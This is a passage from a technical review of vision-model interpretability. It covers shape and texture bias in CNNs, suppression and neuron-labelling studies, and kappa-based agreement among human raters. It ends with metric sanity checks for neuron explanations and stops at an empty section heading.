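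On this benchmark, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. The network trained to withstand strong adversarial changes had a lower Shape-Sens than the standard network (0.43 versus 0.56), despite its 74% shape bias. Its shape bias was high because it had largely stopped following the textures in the cue-conflict images. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers with fewer and fewer bits, the networks' preference for shape on cue-conflict images grew, while both of the new scores fell along with accuracy.

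BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can combine information only within small patches, also support the new scores. The one limited to patches 9 pixels wide scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected for a model that can't combine information across a whole object.

The evidence for the benchmark as a whole is weaker. Kim and colleagues judged it partly by whether it showed more shape preference in networks trained with methods they expected to increase that preference. It did so for all four groups of methods. Cue-conflict images showed a significant increase for only one group, and a significant decrease for another, training on blended or partly masked images. But when the team used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the benchmark no longer showed the expected increases. The two scores also come from different classes, so a network that is good at recognizing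 hourglasses will look more sensitive to shape. And white contours on black are the kind of unfamiliar picture that the 2018 team wanted to avoid, although CNNs named 46% of them correctly.

"Shape" can also mean the arrangement of parts, which neither test isolates. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of images, each pair made from one set of 16 square pieces in two arrangements. The pieces might form a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other, for example. Local texture cannot help a model tell the two images apart, because it is identical in both. A model gets credit only if it recognises both images, so with nine categories a guesser would succeed on about one pair in 81.

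Training on stylised images, training against adversarial changes and keeping only the strongest activations all increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so they are related but far from interchangeable. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar ImageNet accuracies (76% and 75%), but the first recognised both images in 24% of pairs and the second, which had learned from images paired with text, did so in 78%.

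### Preference, reliance and encoding

These disagreements are easier to follow if we separate three properties of a network. Its cue preference is whether it classifies by shape or texture when the two conflict. Its reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when that cue is removed. It encodes a cue if an observer can decode the cue from its internal activity, whether or not its output depends on that cue.

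These can differ greatly. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, and some wrong class always gets 1 point from the background.

| Image | Points | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | Cat 5, wrong class 1 | Cat |
| Cat with its texture removed | Cat 2, wrong class 1 | Cat |
| Cat with its shape removed | Cat 3, wrong class 1 | Cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | Elephant 3, cat 2, wrong class 1 | Elephant |

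When shape and texture conflict, the network always classifies by texture, so its shape bias is 0%. Its accuracy doesn't drop when texture is removed, because shape alone is enough to classify the image. The network also encodes both cues, since it has to detect each one to assign points for it.

Real networks show part of this pattern. Hermann and colleagues could extract more shape information from a CNN's later layers than its classifications reflected. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained a small three-layer read-out on its activity to mark which pixels belonged to an object. The read-out's masks had a mean IoU of 79.8%. Training the whole network for the task raised this only to 82.2%, while a read-out from an untrained network got 58.0%. A network that usually classifies images by texture can therefore contain nearly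 all the information needed to outline an object.

### Removing one cue

Showing reliance requires a suppression test, which weakens one property of an image and measures the loss of accuracy. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that such tests are better evidence about ordinary recognition than tests with conflicting cues. Besides the leaks, the paper objects that style transfer puts texture on the background as well as the object, which gives a network more texture than shape to work with. The silhouettes cut from texture in 2018 avoided this problem, and networks showed a weaker texture bias on them. The paper also objects that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which might have drawn their attention to shape.

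The team used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture by smoothing each photograph with a bilateral filter. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

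| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The paper concludes that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. The pattern held broadly, with shuffling doing more harm than smoothing for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Recognition of some classes, including zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, depended unusually little on local shape. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, and many trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

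Shuffling also adds sharp lines where the pieces meet. As a control, the team drew those lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after shuffling. The lines account for up to half of the loss in that network, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91% with the lines alone and 35% after shuffling, so most of its loss came from the shuffling itself.

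More seriously, the two edits were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, shuffling left 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left 52% of the texture information. A filter that keeps strong edges will also keep bold textures such as stripes and spots. A network might therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling is the stronger edit.

People also found the shuffled images harder, so their results can be used to correct roughly for this. The basic ResNet-50 kept 37% as much of its accuracy as people did after shuffling (28 / 76) and 82% as much after smoothing (80 / 98). Shuffling therefore still reduced the model's accuracy more than smoothing did after the correction, but this assumes that people's losses fairly measure what each edit destroys.

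### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put the two edits on one scale. They first show that existing measures cannot do this. Moving a photograph five pixels sideways leaves the object as easy to recognise but greatly reduces the photograph's shape scores, because those scores compare edges at matching positions. A large fall in a shape score therefore need not mean the image has lost much information about its category.

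Their Semantic Degradation Index measures how much harder it becomes to tell categories apart.

1. Describe every unedited image by a long list of wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly patterns of different widths and directions appear in each part of the image.
2. Compress these lists and find up to 15 directions that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Describe the edited images in the same way and place them along the same directions.
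4. Compare how far apart the categories are with how spread out each category is.

For edit *c*, let **z**<sub>i</sub> be the position of image *i*, **μ**<sub>k</sub> the average position of the *n<sub>k</sub>* images in category *k*, and **μ** the average of all images. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$J_c = \frac{\sum_k n_k \|\mu_k - \mu\|^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \|z_i - \mu_k\|^2} \qquad \mathrm{SDI}_c = 1 - \frac{J_c}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

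Suppose there are two categories with two images each, and only one direction. Before blurring, the cat images are at 1 and 3 and the dog images at 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so *J* = (2 × 9 + 2 × 9) / 4 = 9. After blurring, the cat images are at 2 and 4 and the dog images at 6 and 8. The category averages are now 3 and 7 and the overall average is still 5, so *J* = (2 × 4 + 2 × 4) / 4 = 4. The index is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56, so the images have lost 56% of their separability.

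Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion, which bends an image smoothly, to disrupt shape. They applied each edit at many strengths and compared edits with similar index values. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, so the researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture. Five vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than the CNNs under both edits.

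The change of edits probably explains more of the reversal than the matching does. With each edit at one chosen setting and no matching, four of the five CNNs did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Only EfficientNet did better under blur, with 75% against 73%. In the 2025 experiment, a ResNet-50 kept only 28% after a 6 × 6 shuffle. Bending an image disrupts shape much less than cutting it up, and Gaussian blur weakens edges more than the earlier smoothing filter does. To find out what matching contributes, researchers would have to put the original shuffling and smoothing on the new scale.

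The scale measures how much information the wavelet coefficients carry about categories, but people and trained networks may rely on different information. Blur directly affects the finest wavelet patterns, while distortion mostly moves patterns around, so blur and distortion with the same index value may remove different amounts of the features that a CNN uses. The coefficients also depend on position, so a small shift might change the index.

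Jiang and colleagues also fitted the directions to the same 800 images that define the unedited score, after compressing each image to at most 512 numbers. With so many numbers for so few images, the method can find directions that separate the categories partly by chance. Any edit would disturb that chance separation, even one that removed nothing useful. Three other formulas for the distance between categories gave broadly similar trends, but changing the formula does not test the choice of features. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these edits, models, images and features.

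Neither suppression study settles whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture, because the answer depends on how the images are edited. ResNet-50 loses 72% of its accuracy when pieces 37 pixels wide are shuffled, but concluding that it relies on shape requires an assumption about what shuffling removes.

### Counting shape and texture neurons

Islam and colleagues applied the labels to neurons inside the network. They repainted photographs of single objects with five different textures, then paired the resulting images. A shape pair shows the same photograph in two different textures, while a texture pair shows objects from different categories in the same texture. If a neuron encodes shape, its activations for the two images should be correlated across shape pairs.

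For each neuron *i*, they computed the correlation ρ<sub>i</sub> between its activations across all the shape pairs, and did the same for the texture pairs. If the activations follow a bell curve, the correlation gives a lower limit on the information that the two activations share:

$$\mathrm{MI}_i \geq -\tfrac{1}{2} \log(1 - \rho_i^2)$$

They then added up the correlations for shape and for texture. They used a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that sum to 1, to divide the layer's neurons among shape, texture and a "residual" for everything else. In the last stage of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons, this assigned 349 to shape and 692 to texture. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the counts were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. For BagNet-9, which processes only tiny patches, they were 276 for shape and 841 for texture.

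These comparisons fit what we know about the networks, but the figure of 349 shape neurons is calculated from a total of correlations, not by identifying individual neurons. A hundred neurons with a correlation of 0.9 would get the same count as 900 neurons with a correlation of 0.1, because both total 90. The softmax also gives every category some share, so the method will report shape neurons in almost any network. Islam and colleagues caution that the absolute numbers depend on such choices and recommend using them to compare networks. Network Dissection found 499 texture detectors in the same ResNet-50 layer, counting materials and colours as textures.

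To test particular neurons, the researchers ranked them by how much information each one shared across shape pairs or texture pairs. In one experiment, they kept only the highest-ranked neurons and trained a new read-out on them. Texture neurons worked better for the ImageNet network, and shape neurons worked better for the one trained on stylised images. In a second experiment, they set the top neurons to zero without retraining the read-out. The table shows the mean IoU on ordinary photographs for outlining objects and for assigning each pixel a category, after they removed 300 neurons.

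| Neurons removed | ImageNet network: outline | ImageNet network: category | Stylised network: outline | Stylised network: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| Texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| Residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

The label on a neuron was a poor guide to what removing it would do, though some of these results support the labels. In the ImageNet network, removing shape neurons harmed performance on outlines more than removing texture neurons did, and in the stylised network, removing shape neurons harmed performance on categories most. But in the stylised network, removing *texture* neurons harmed performance on outlines most, even though that task should depend most on shape. In the ImageNet network, shape and texture neurons were equally important for categories, to within half a point.

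Islam and colleagues emphasise that losing shape neurons hurt the stylised network more than the ImageNet network. Losing residual neurons did too, which suggests that the stylised network's read-out was more fragile in general. The starting scores also match those the paper gives elsewhere for a one-layer read-out on the ImageNet network and a three-layer read-out on the stylised one. If the table does mix read-out depths, only comparisons within a network are safe.

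The researchers damaged a read-out that they had added, so even a clear result would have shown only which neurons that read-out depends on. ResNet-50's own classifier might use the same neurons differently.

### From a biased network to a single unit

It is tempting to reason that if a network is biased towards texture, most of its units must detect texture. A simple model shows why this does not follow. Let *s* be the strength of the shape evidence in an image and *t* the strength of the texture evidence, and suppose that unit *i* has activation α<sub>i</sub>*s* + β<sub>i</sub>*t*. If the class score is a sum of activations with weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, then

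$$\sum_i w_i(\alpha_i s + \beta_i t) = \Big(\sum_i w_i \alpha_i\Big)s + \Big(\sum_i w_i \beta_i\Big)t$$

The network's answers depend only on the two totals in brackets. In a network of ten units with weights of 1, the totals are 2 and 8 if every unit has α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. They are the same in a second network where two units respond only to shape and eight only to texture, each with a strength of 1. The two networks therefore give the same answer to every cue-conflict image, although the second has eight pure texture units and the first has none.

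Real networks are not this simple, but the estimates by Islam and colleagues support the same conclusion. They estimate that the last layer before the classifier has 729 shape and 1,299 texture neurons in AlexNet, and 710 and 1,321 in VGG-16. The mixtures are almost identical, yet AlexNet's shape bias is 43% and VGG-16's is 17%. Training ResNet-50 on stylised images also changed the estimated shares of shape and texture neurons in its last two stages, but hardly changed them in the first three. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a unit in an early layer from a large shift in the whole network's bias.

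Labelling a unit requires recording its activations, and the separated images in REFINED-BIAS would be a good start, since a texture unit should respond to the rearranged patches of some class and not to contours alone. Colour needs a separate check because style transfer copies colours along with surface patterns. Two images repainted with the same moss are both green, so a channel that responds only to green will be strongly active for both and weakly active for two images repainted with gravel. Its activations will correlate across texture pairs, and the method will count it towards texture. Converting the pairs to greyscale and computing the correlations again would show how many of the "texture neurons" were responding to colour.

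## How far human raters agree

Researchers usually check an automatic label against human judgement, which is often the only standard available because a hidden unit has no known correct label. Bau and colleagues asked people whether Network Dissection's labels fitted, and MILAN's phrases were compared with human descriptions. If three people look at the same patches and write "moss", "green" and "rough surfaces", a low score for the automatic label can reflect their disagreement as much as a fault in the method.

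Raters can agree on a wrong label. Suppose a unit responds to green and its top-activating images all show lawns. Ten raters might all write "grass", because people tend to name objects before colours. Only a further test, such as showing the unit a photograph of a green wall, would reveal the mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be high by chance when raters give most units the same label. Suppose two raters sort 100 units into "texture" and "shape", and each calls 80 units "texture" and 20 "shape". If they agree on 72 units, that is only slightly more than the 68 expected by chance.

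| | Second rater: texture | Second rater: shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: texture | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| First rater: shape | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If both had assigned their labels at random in these proportions, they would both have said "texture" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of units and "shape" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement two raters fill. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance, then

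$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.72 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.125$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The value of 0.125 is consistent with the table, where the second rater gave the label "shape" to only six of the 20 units that the first rater gave it to, and chance would have produced four. If each rater had used the two labels equally often, the same 72% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.44.

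Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer. If three people label a unit "texture", "texture" and "shape", one pair in three agrees. The average of these shares over all items is *p<sub>o</sub>*. To get *p<sub>e</sub>*, the method squares each category's share of all the answers and adds up the squares. It then combines *p<sub>o</sub>* and *p<sub>e</sub>* with the same formula as before.

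### Naming shapes and textures in pictures

People can disagree about "shape" and "texture" even in single images, with no network involved. Kim and colleagues showed 88 people three ordinary photographs of each class, then asked them to name the class that a cue came from. Twenty-two of them saw cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and named both classes. The other 66 saw the team's redesigned images, which show one cue each.

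| Images | Cue | Correct answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Cue-conflict | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |
| Redesigned | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| Redesigned | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |

The 0.29 is low. If people used the 16 categories equally often, it means two of them gave the same answer for an image's texture about 34% of the time. Even this may overstate how well they recognised textures. Two people who are each right 42% of the time, and otherwise guess evenly among the other 15 categories, would agree only about 20% of the time. The extra agreement must come from images that were easy for nearly everyone, from shared wrong answers, or from both.

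People did much better on the redesigned images, partly because the team had picked distinctive classes and removed unclear images by hand before testing whether people could recognise the rest. The older set includes boats and cars, whose metal surfaces do little to identify the class. The tasks also differed, since only the cue-conflict group had to find two answers in one picture. So people can agree closely on what counts as a texture when someone has selected clear examples, but the patches that activate a hidden unit are not selected for clarity.

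### Nine raters on a five-point scale

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked people to rate explanations of a network's components. The system they tested stores statistics about each component, such as the classes it responds to, and a language model uses these to answer questions like "what does filter 81 detect?" Nine evaluators, from beginners to experts, rated answers about a generative model of faces, and nine rated answers about a small CNN. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and coherence. The table gives the average score across all seven qualities.

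| Measure | Generative model | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluations | 315 | 297 |
| Average score | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Two raters gave the same score | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Two raters were within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |

Raters who never read the answers could match the figures for scores within one point, which Chouman and colleagues describe as strong practical agreement. Suppose every rater gives a 3 in 30% of cases, a 4 in 40% and a 5 in 30%, whatever the answer says. The average score is then 4.0, and two raters give the same score 34% of the time and scores within one point of each other 82% of the time.

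The kappa used here counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a full disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, can give partial credit for near misses, and it is also close to zero for both models.

The team's explanation is that experts were stricter, scoring on average 0.41 points below beginners for the generative model and 0.65 points below for the CNN. A constant gap like this lowers agreement even if everyone ranks the explanations in the same order. As support, the team report that evaluators tended to agree on which of the seven qualities deserved higher scores. They measured this with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.260 for the generative model but only 0.083 for the CNN. Nine people who ranked the qualities at random would average about 0.11, so the CNN result doesn't support this explanation. Computing agreement separately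 for beginners and experts would be a better test.

The explanations may also have been about equally good, leaving little for raters to agree on. In either case, the average score of 4 suggests that people liked the answers, but we can't use these ratings to determine which answers were better. Raters judged how good an explanation seemed, and none of them independently named a component, so the near-zero kappa does not measure how far people would agree on what a filter detects.

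### Several people describing one unit

The descriptions collected for MILAN come closer to that question, because three people described each unit. All were workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk who had a good record there and passed a short test. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* scores automatic labels against these descriptions using BERTScore, which compares two phrases by the similarity of their words in context. BERTScore could also compare the three people with one another, and it suits free text, since "lawn" and "grass" should count as nearly the same. But it doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two people describing quite different units may both write something like "the edges of objects", and their shared words will raise the score.

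*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* used MILAN's human descriptions as the standard for scoring explanation methods. Giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored better than any real method, even though the word gives no information about any particular unit. The paper suggests that noise and disagreement among the annotators may be the cause, and judges the dataset unreliable as ground truth.

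Calculating kappa would have revealed this, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one rater calls all 100 units "texture" and another calls 80 of them "texture". They agree on 80% of units, but the agreement expected by chance is also 80% (1 × 0.8), so kappa is 0. For free text, a simple remedy would be to measure how similar descriptions of *different* units are and subtract that baseline from the similarity between descriptions of the same unit.

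### Experts reading mammograms

Experts might agree better than crowd workers because they share a technical vocabulary. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) trained four networks to tell whether a patch of a breast X-ray contained cancer. Two breast-imaging radiologists and a medical physicist then looked at the patches that most activated individual units. The researchers surveyed them on 40 to 50 units from one network's final layer, asking whether each unit's patches showed a recognisable phenomenon and, if so, what it was and how it related to breast cancer.

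The team compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many matched, including "masses with spiculated edge" and "architectural distortion". One unit responded to the pectoral muscle, which has no BI-RADS category. Some units had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to a mix of things, such as masses and calcium deposits.

The matches are interesting because the networks had learned only from labels of "cancer" or "no cancer", not from the radiologists' categories. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often the three readers independently chose the same description. The readers also co-wrote the paper, and the team picked some units because their top patches mostly contained cancer.

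Raters who share a vocabulary can also make the same mistakes. If a unit responds to any small bright speck, three radiologists may all call it a calcification detector, because in their work small bright specks usually are calcifications. The paper also says that the CNNs "use" breast density to make predictions. The readers could see that dense tissue activated certain units, but not whether the classification depended on those units.

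### Matching images without naming them

People can recognise what a unit's images have in common even when they would struggle to name it. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested this with a matching task in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*.

1. For one channel, find the 48 images out of a million that activate it most and the 48 that activate it least.
2. Split each set into two clusters of 24.
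3. Show a participant one cluster as the target, with two others below it, one of high-activation images and one of low-activation images.
4. Ask which of the two best matches the target.

The experiment used the 50 channels whose activity varied most in the last layer of each of four networks with the same design. Between 33 and 38 people per network passed the attention checks. The paper reports accuracy but not kappa, which can be roughly estimated from accuracy. If two people are each right with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Guessers would agree half the time, so kappa is (2*p* − 1)². This assumes all channels are equally hard; if they are not, the true value would be higher.

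| How the network learned | Accuracy | Rough kappa |
|---|---|---|
| From a million labelled photographs | 96% | 0.85 |
| From 10,000 photographs without labels | 87% | 0.55 |
| No training | 68% | 0.13 |
| Without labels, last layer only | 60% | 0.04 |

For the fully trained network, people clearly saw something in common, but they may not all have seen the same thing. One person could match two clusters of lawns because both are green, and another because both show grass.

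The second row matters more for functional roles because its channels had none inside the network. That network learned by compressing its input one layer at a time, with no task, and the channels came from its last layer, so no later layer used them. People still matched the channels' images correctly 87% of the time. People can therefore readily recognise a pattern in a unit's images when the network makes no use of that unit. Even the untrained network, whose learnable weights were random, produced clusters that people matched better than chance.

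### Judging a visible effect

Agreement tends to be higher when people judge something they can see directly. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) changed internal features of FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. These features are directions found by a trained add-on to the model, not single units. Annotators saw the prompt, the original image and the image generated from the same random starting point after the change. They chose from a fixed list of answers to one question, such as whether the cat had disappeared, without knowing which change the team had made.

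Three annotators labelled 1,524 such pairs across five experiments. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.60 to 0.86 within individual experiments. Five other experiments had only one annotator, so human agreement can't be calculated for them.

The task is easier than naming a unit because the answers were fixed in advance, the annotators could compare against the original image, and a missing cat is easy to see. The annotators also did not have to work out what the feature was for. The researchers inferred that from the counts.

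Even here, agreement could depend on where raters drew the line. In one experiment, annotators judged whether an object was still recognisably a baseball bat. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, but a vision-language model given the same instructions agreed with them only 49% of the time. The model labelled 53 of 114 objects as clear bats when the annotators had labelled them as sticks. The change removed the bat's identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of images by the annotators' labels, and in 37.5% by the model's. Mazur and colleagues found that the direction of the comparison with the alternative change stayed the same, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the rater.

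Few kappa values of this kind exist for units in vision models. People answered questions about individual units in the studies of MILAN, the mammogram networks and the matching task, but none of these studies gives a chance-corrected figure for how far people agree on a unit's name or role. This agreement would be simple to measure. Several people could independently sort the same units into "colour", "texture", "shape", "object" and "none of these", with units from an untrained network mixed in as a control.

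A high kappa in that study would show agreement only about what activates the units, because photographs do not show what later layers do with the units' output. To judge a unit's role, raters would need to see what changes when someone alters the unit, as they did with FLUX. In a classifier, that change is a shift in class scores, which a computer can measure without raters.

### Making crowd ratings cheaper

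Cost is one reason the evidence is thin. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce it in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Earlier studies mostly had raters judge whether a label fitted a unit's top-activating images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues instead ask raters which images contain the labelled concept, then correlate those answers with the unit's activation over the whole probe dataset. Having three people check all 50,000 images for one label would cost $600 at $0.004 per judgement.

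Checking a random sample is cheaper but usually fails, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none. The team therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let *ā<sub>i</sub>* be the unit's activation on image *i* and *c̄<sub>i</sub>* the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is the average of *ā<sub>i</sub>c̄<sub>i</sub>* over all *N* images. The method estimates it from a sample *S* as

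$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\, \bar{a}_i \bar{c}_i$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of picking image *i*. An image that is 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be at random counts for a hundredth as much. The best choice of *q<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the size of *ā<sub>i</sub>c̄<sub>i</sub>*, but nobody knows *c̄<sub>i</sub>* before asking the raters. The team substitute a guess from SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches a text. This gave similar accuracy to random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

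Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with five units whose labels were clear, such as "lizard", crowd workers disagreed with the dataset's own labels 13% of the time. For a rare concept, that is enough to produce more false sightings than true ones. The team combine ratings using Bayes' rule. If π is the probability before any ratings that the concept is present, η is the error rate, and *y* of *m* raters say yes, then

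$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi (1-\eta)^y \eta^{m-y}}{\pi (1-\eta)^y \eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\, \eta^y (1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

If π is 1% and two raters both say yes, a majority vote would count the concept as present, but the formula gives only a 31% probability that it is. If π is 60%, the same answers give 99%. Taking π for each image from SigLIP cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the savings let the team test 1,000 unit-label pairs, with two raters and 90 images per pair, for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

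The saving makes the human evaluation depend partly on a model. When two raters disagree, their answers cancel out and the formula returns π, which comes from SigLIP. This matters because Linear Explanations, the labelling method that won the comparison, also used SigLIP to choose its labels. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with π fixed at 1% for every image. Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead on ResNet-50 is uncertain. Its average correlation there was 0.178 (standard error 0.011), against 0.158 (standard error 0.013) for the runner-up.

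Kappa values from different studies are also hard to compare, because kappa depends on how common the concept is as well as on how accurate the raters are. If two raters make independent errors at the 13% error rate, they agree on 77% of images regardless of how common the concept is. Their kappa is 0.55 if the concept appears in half of the images, but only 0.05 if it appears in 1% of them, because both raters then say no to most images and would often agree by chance.

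The formula also assumes that raters err independently. If π is 50% and two people say yes, it gives a probability of 98% that the concept is present. But if the second person makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because both take salamanders for lizards, the second answer adds nothing and the correct figure is 87%. Adding more raters of the same kind would raise the formula's probability without making it more accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest recruiting specialists for concepts that need expert knowledge. They also limit the method to descriptions of what activates a neuron, and say that descriptions of how a neuron affects the model's output will need a different kind of test.

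## Whether a label fits a unit's whole range of activity

Even when raters agree that a unit's top-activating images all show grass, they have checked the label against only a tiny part of the unit's activity. A label can be too broad, so that many images that fit it leave the unit inactive, or too narrow, so that it misses other things that activate the unit. Top-activating images cannot show that a label is too broad, and they show that it is too narrow only if they happen to include the things it misses.

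### A unit that responds to pets

In their work on evaluating neuron explanations, Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a probe dataset of six photographs: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three and inactive on the rest, so "pet" is the right label. They treat a label as a prediction that the unit is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. Recall is then the share of the unit's active images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit.

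| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 (2 of 3) | 1 (2 of 2) | 0.67 (2 of 3) |
| Pet | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) | 1 (3 of 3) |
| Animal | 1 (3 of 3) | 0.50 (3 of 6) | 0.50 (3 of 6) |

Recall cannot tell "animal" from "pet", and precision cannot tell "dog" from "pet". Only IoU picks out the right label. (Some papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept instead, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision.)

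Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top-activating images measures only recall. The raters who checked Network Dissection's labels were asked this question, so they would have had no reason to reject an overly broad label such as "animal".

### One formula for 19 methods

Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 existing evaluation methods, which look very different, share one form. Each takes two lists with one entry per image. The list *a<sub>k</sub>* holds the activations of unit *k*, and *c<sub>t</sub>* records whether the concept *t* is present. The method then computes a score

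$$s_M(a_k, c_t)$$

where *M* is the chosen metric, such as recall or correlation. Methods also differ in the probe dataset, in who or what supplies *c<sub>t</sub>* (annotators, a model or the prompts given to an image generator), and in whether each entry stands for a whole image or a single pixel. Separating these choices makes it possible to test the metric by itself.

The paper tests metrics with two sanity checks, which start from the best available label for a unit. The missing-labels test deletes each positive entry in *c<sub>t</sub>* with a probability of one half, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false positives at random until there are twice as many positives, which makes the label too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.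 The paper ran the checks on real units in vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

The table's example is a perfect unit, active on exactly the 100 images out of 100,000 that contain its concept. It starts with a score of 1 on every metric. The middle columns give its score after each change, and the last two give the paper's results for real units.

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Real units with a drop, deleted | Real units with a drop, doubled |
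|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Here, AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the chance that an image that activates the unit has a higher concept score than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. The mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation on images with and without the concept.

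Five of the 18 metrics pass: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, IoU and F1. IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, because F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Eleven metrics, including all the others in the table, fail at least one check, and two gave inconclusive results.

The failures come mostly from rare concepts. In the example, 99.9% of images lack the concept and produce no activity, and the label counts as correct on all of them when accuracy is computed. When the simulated units were active on more than 10% of images, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test.

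Sampling can also make a good metric fail. Evaluators often save effort by computing a correlation on only a few top-activating images and a few random ones, and this version fails the extra-labels test. The paper used 25 of each. In the example above, about one inactive image in 1,000 carries a false label, so 25 random images have roughly a 2.5% chance of including a falsely labeled one. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the top images, as recall does.

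### Why passing is not enough

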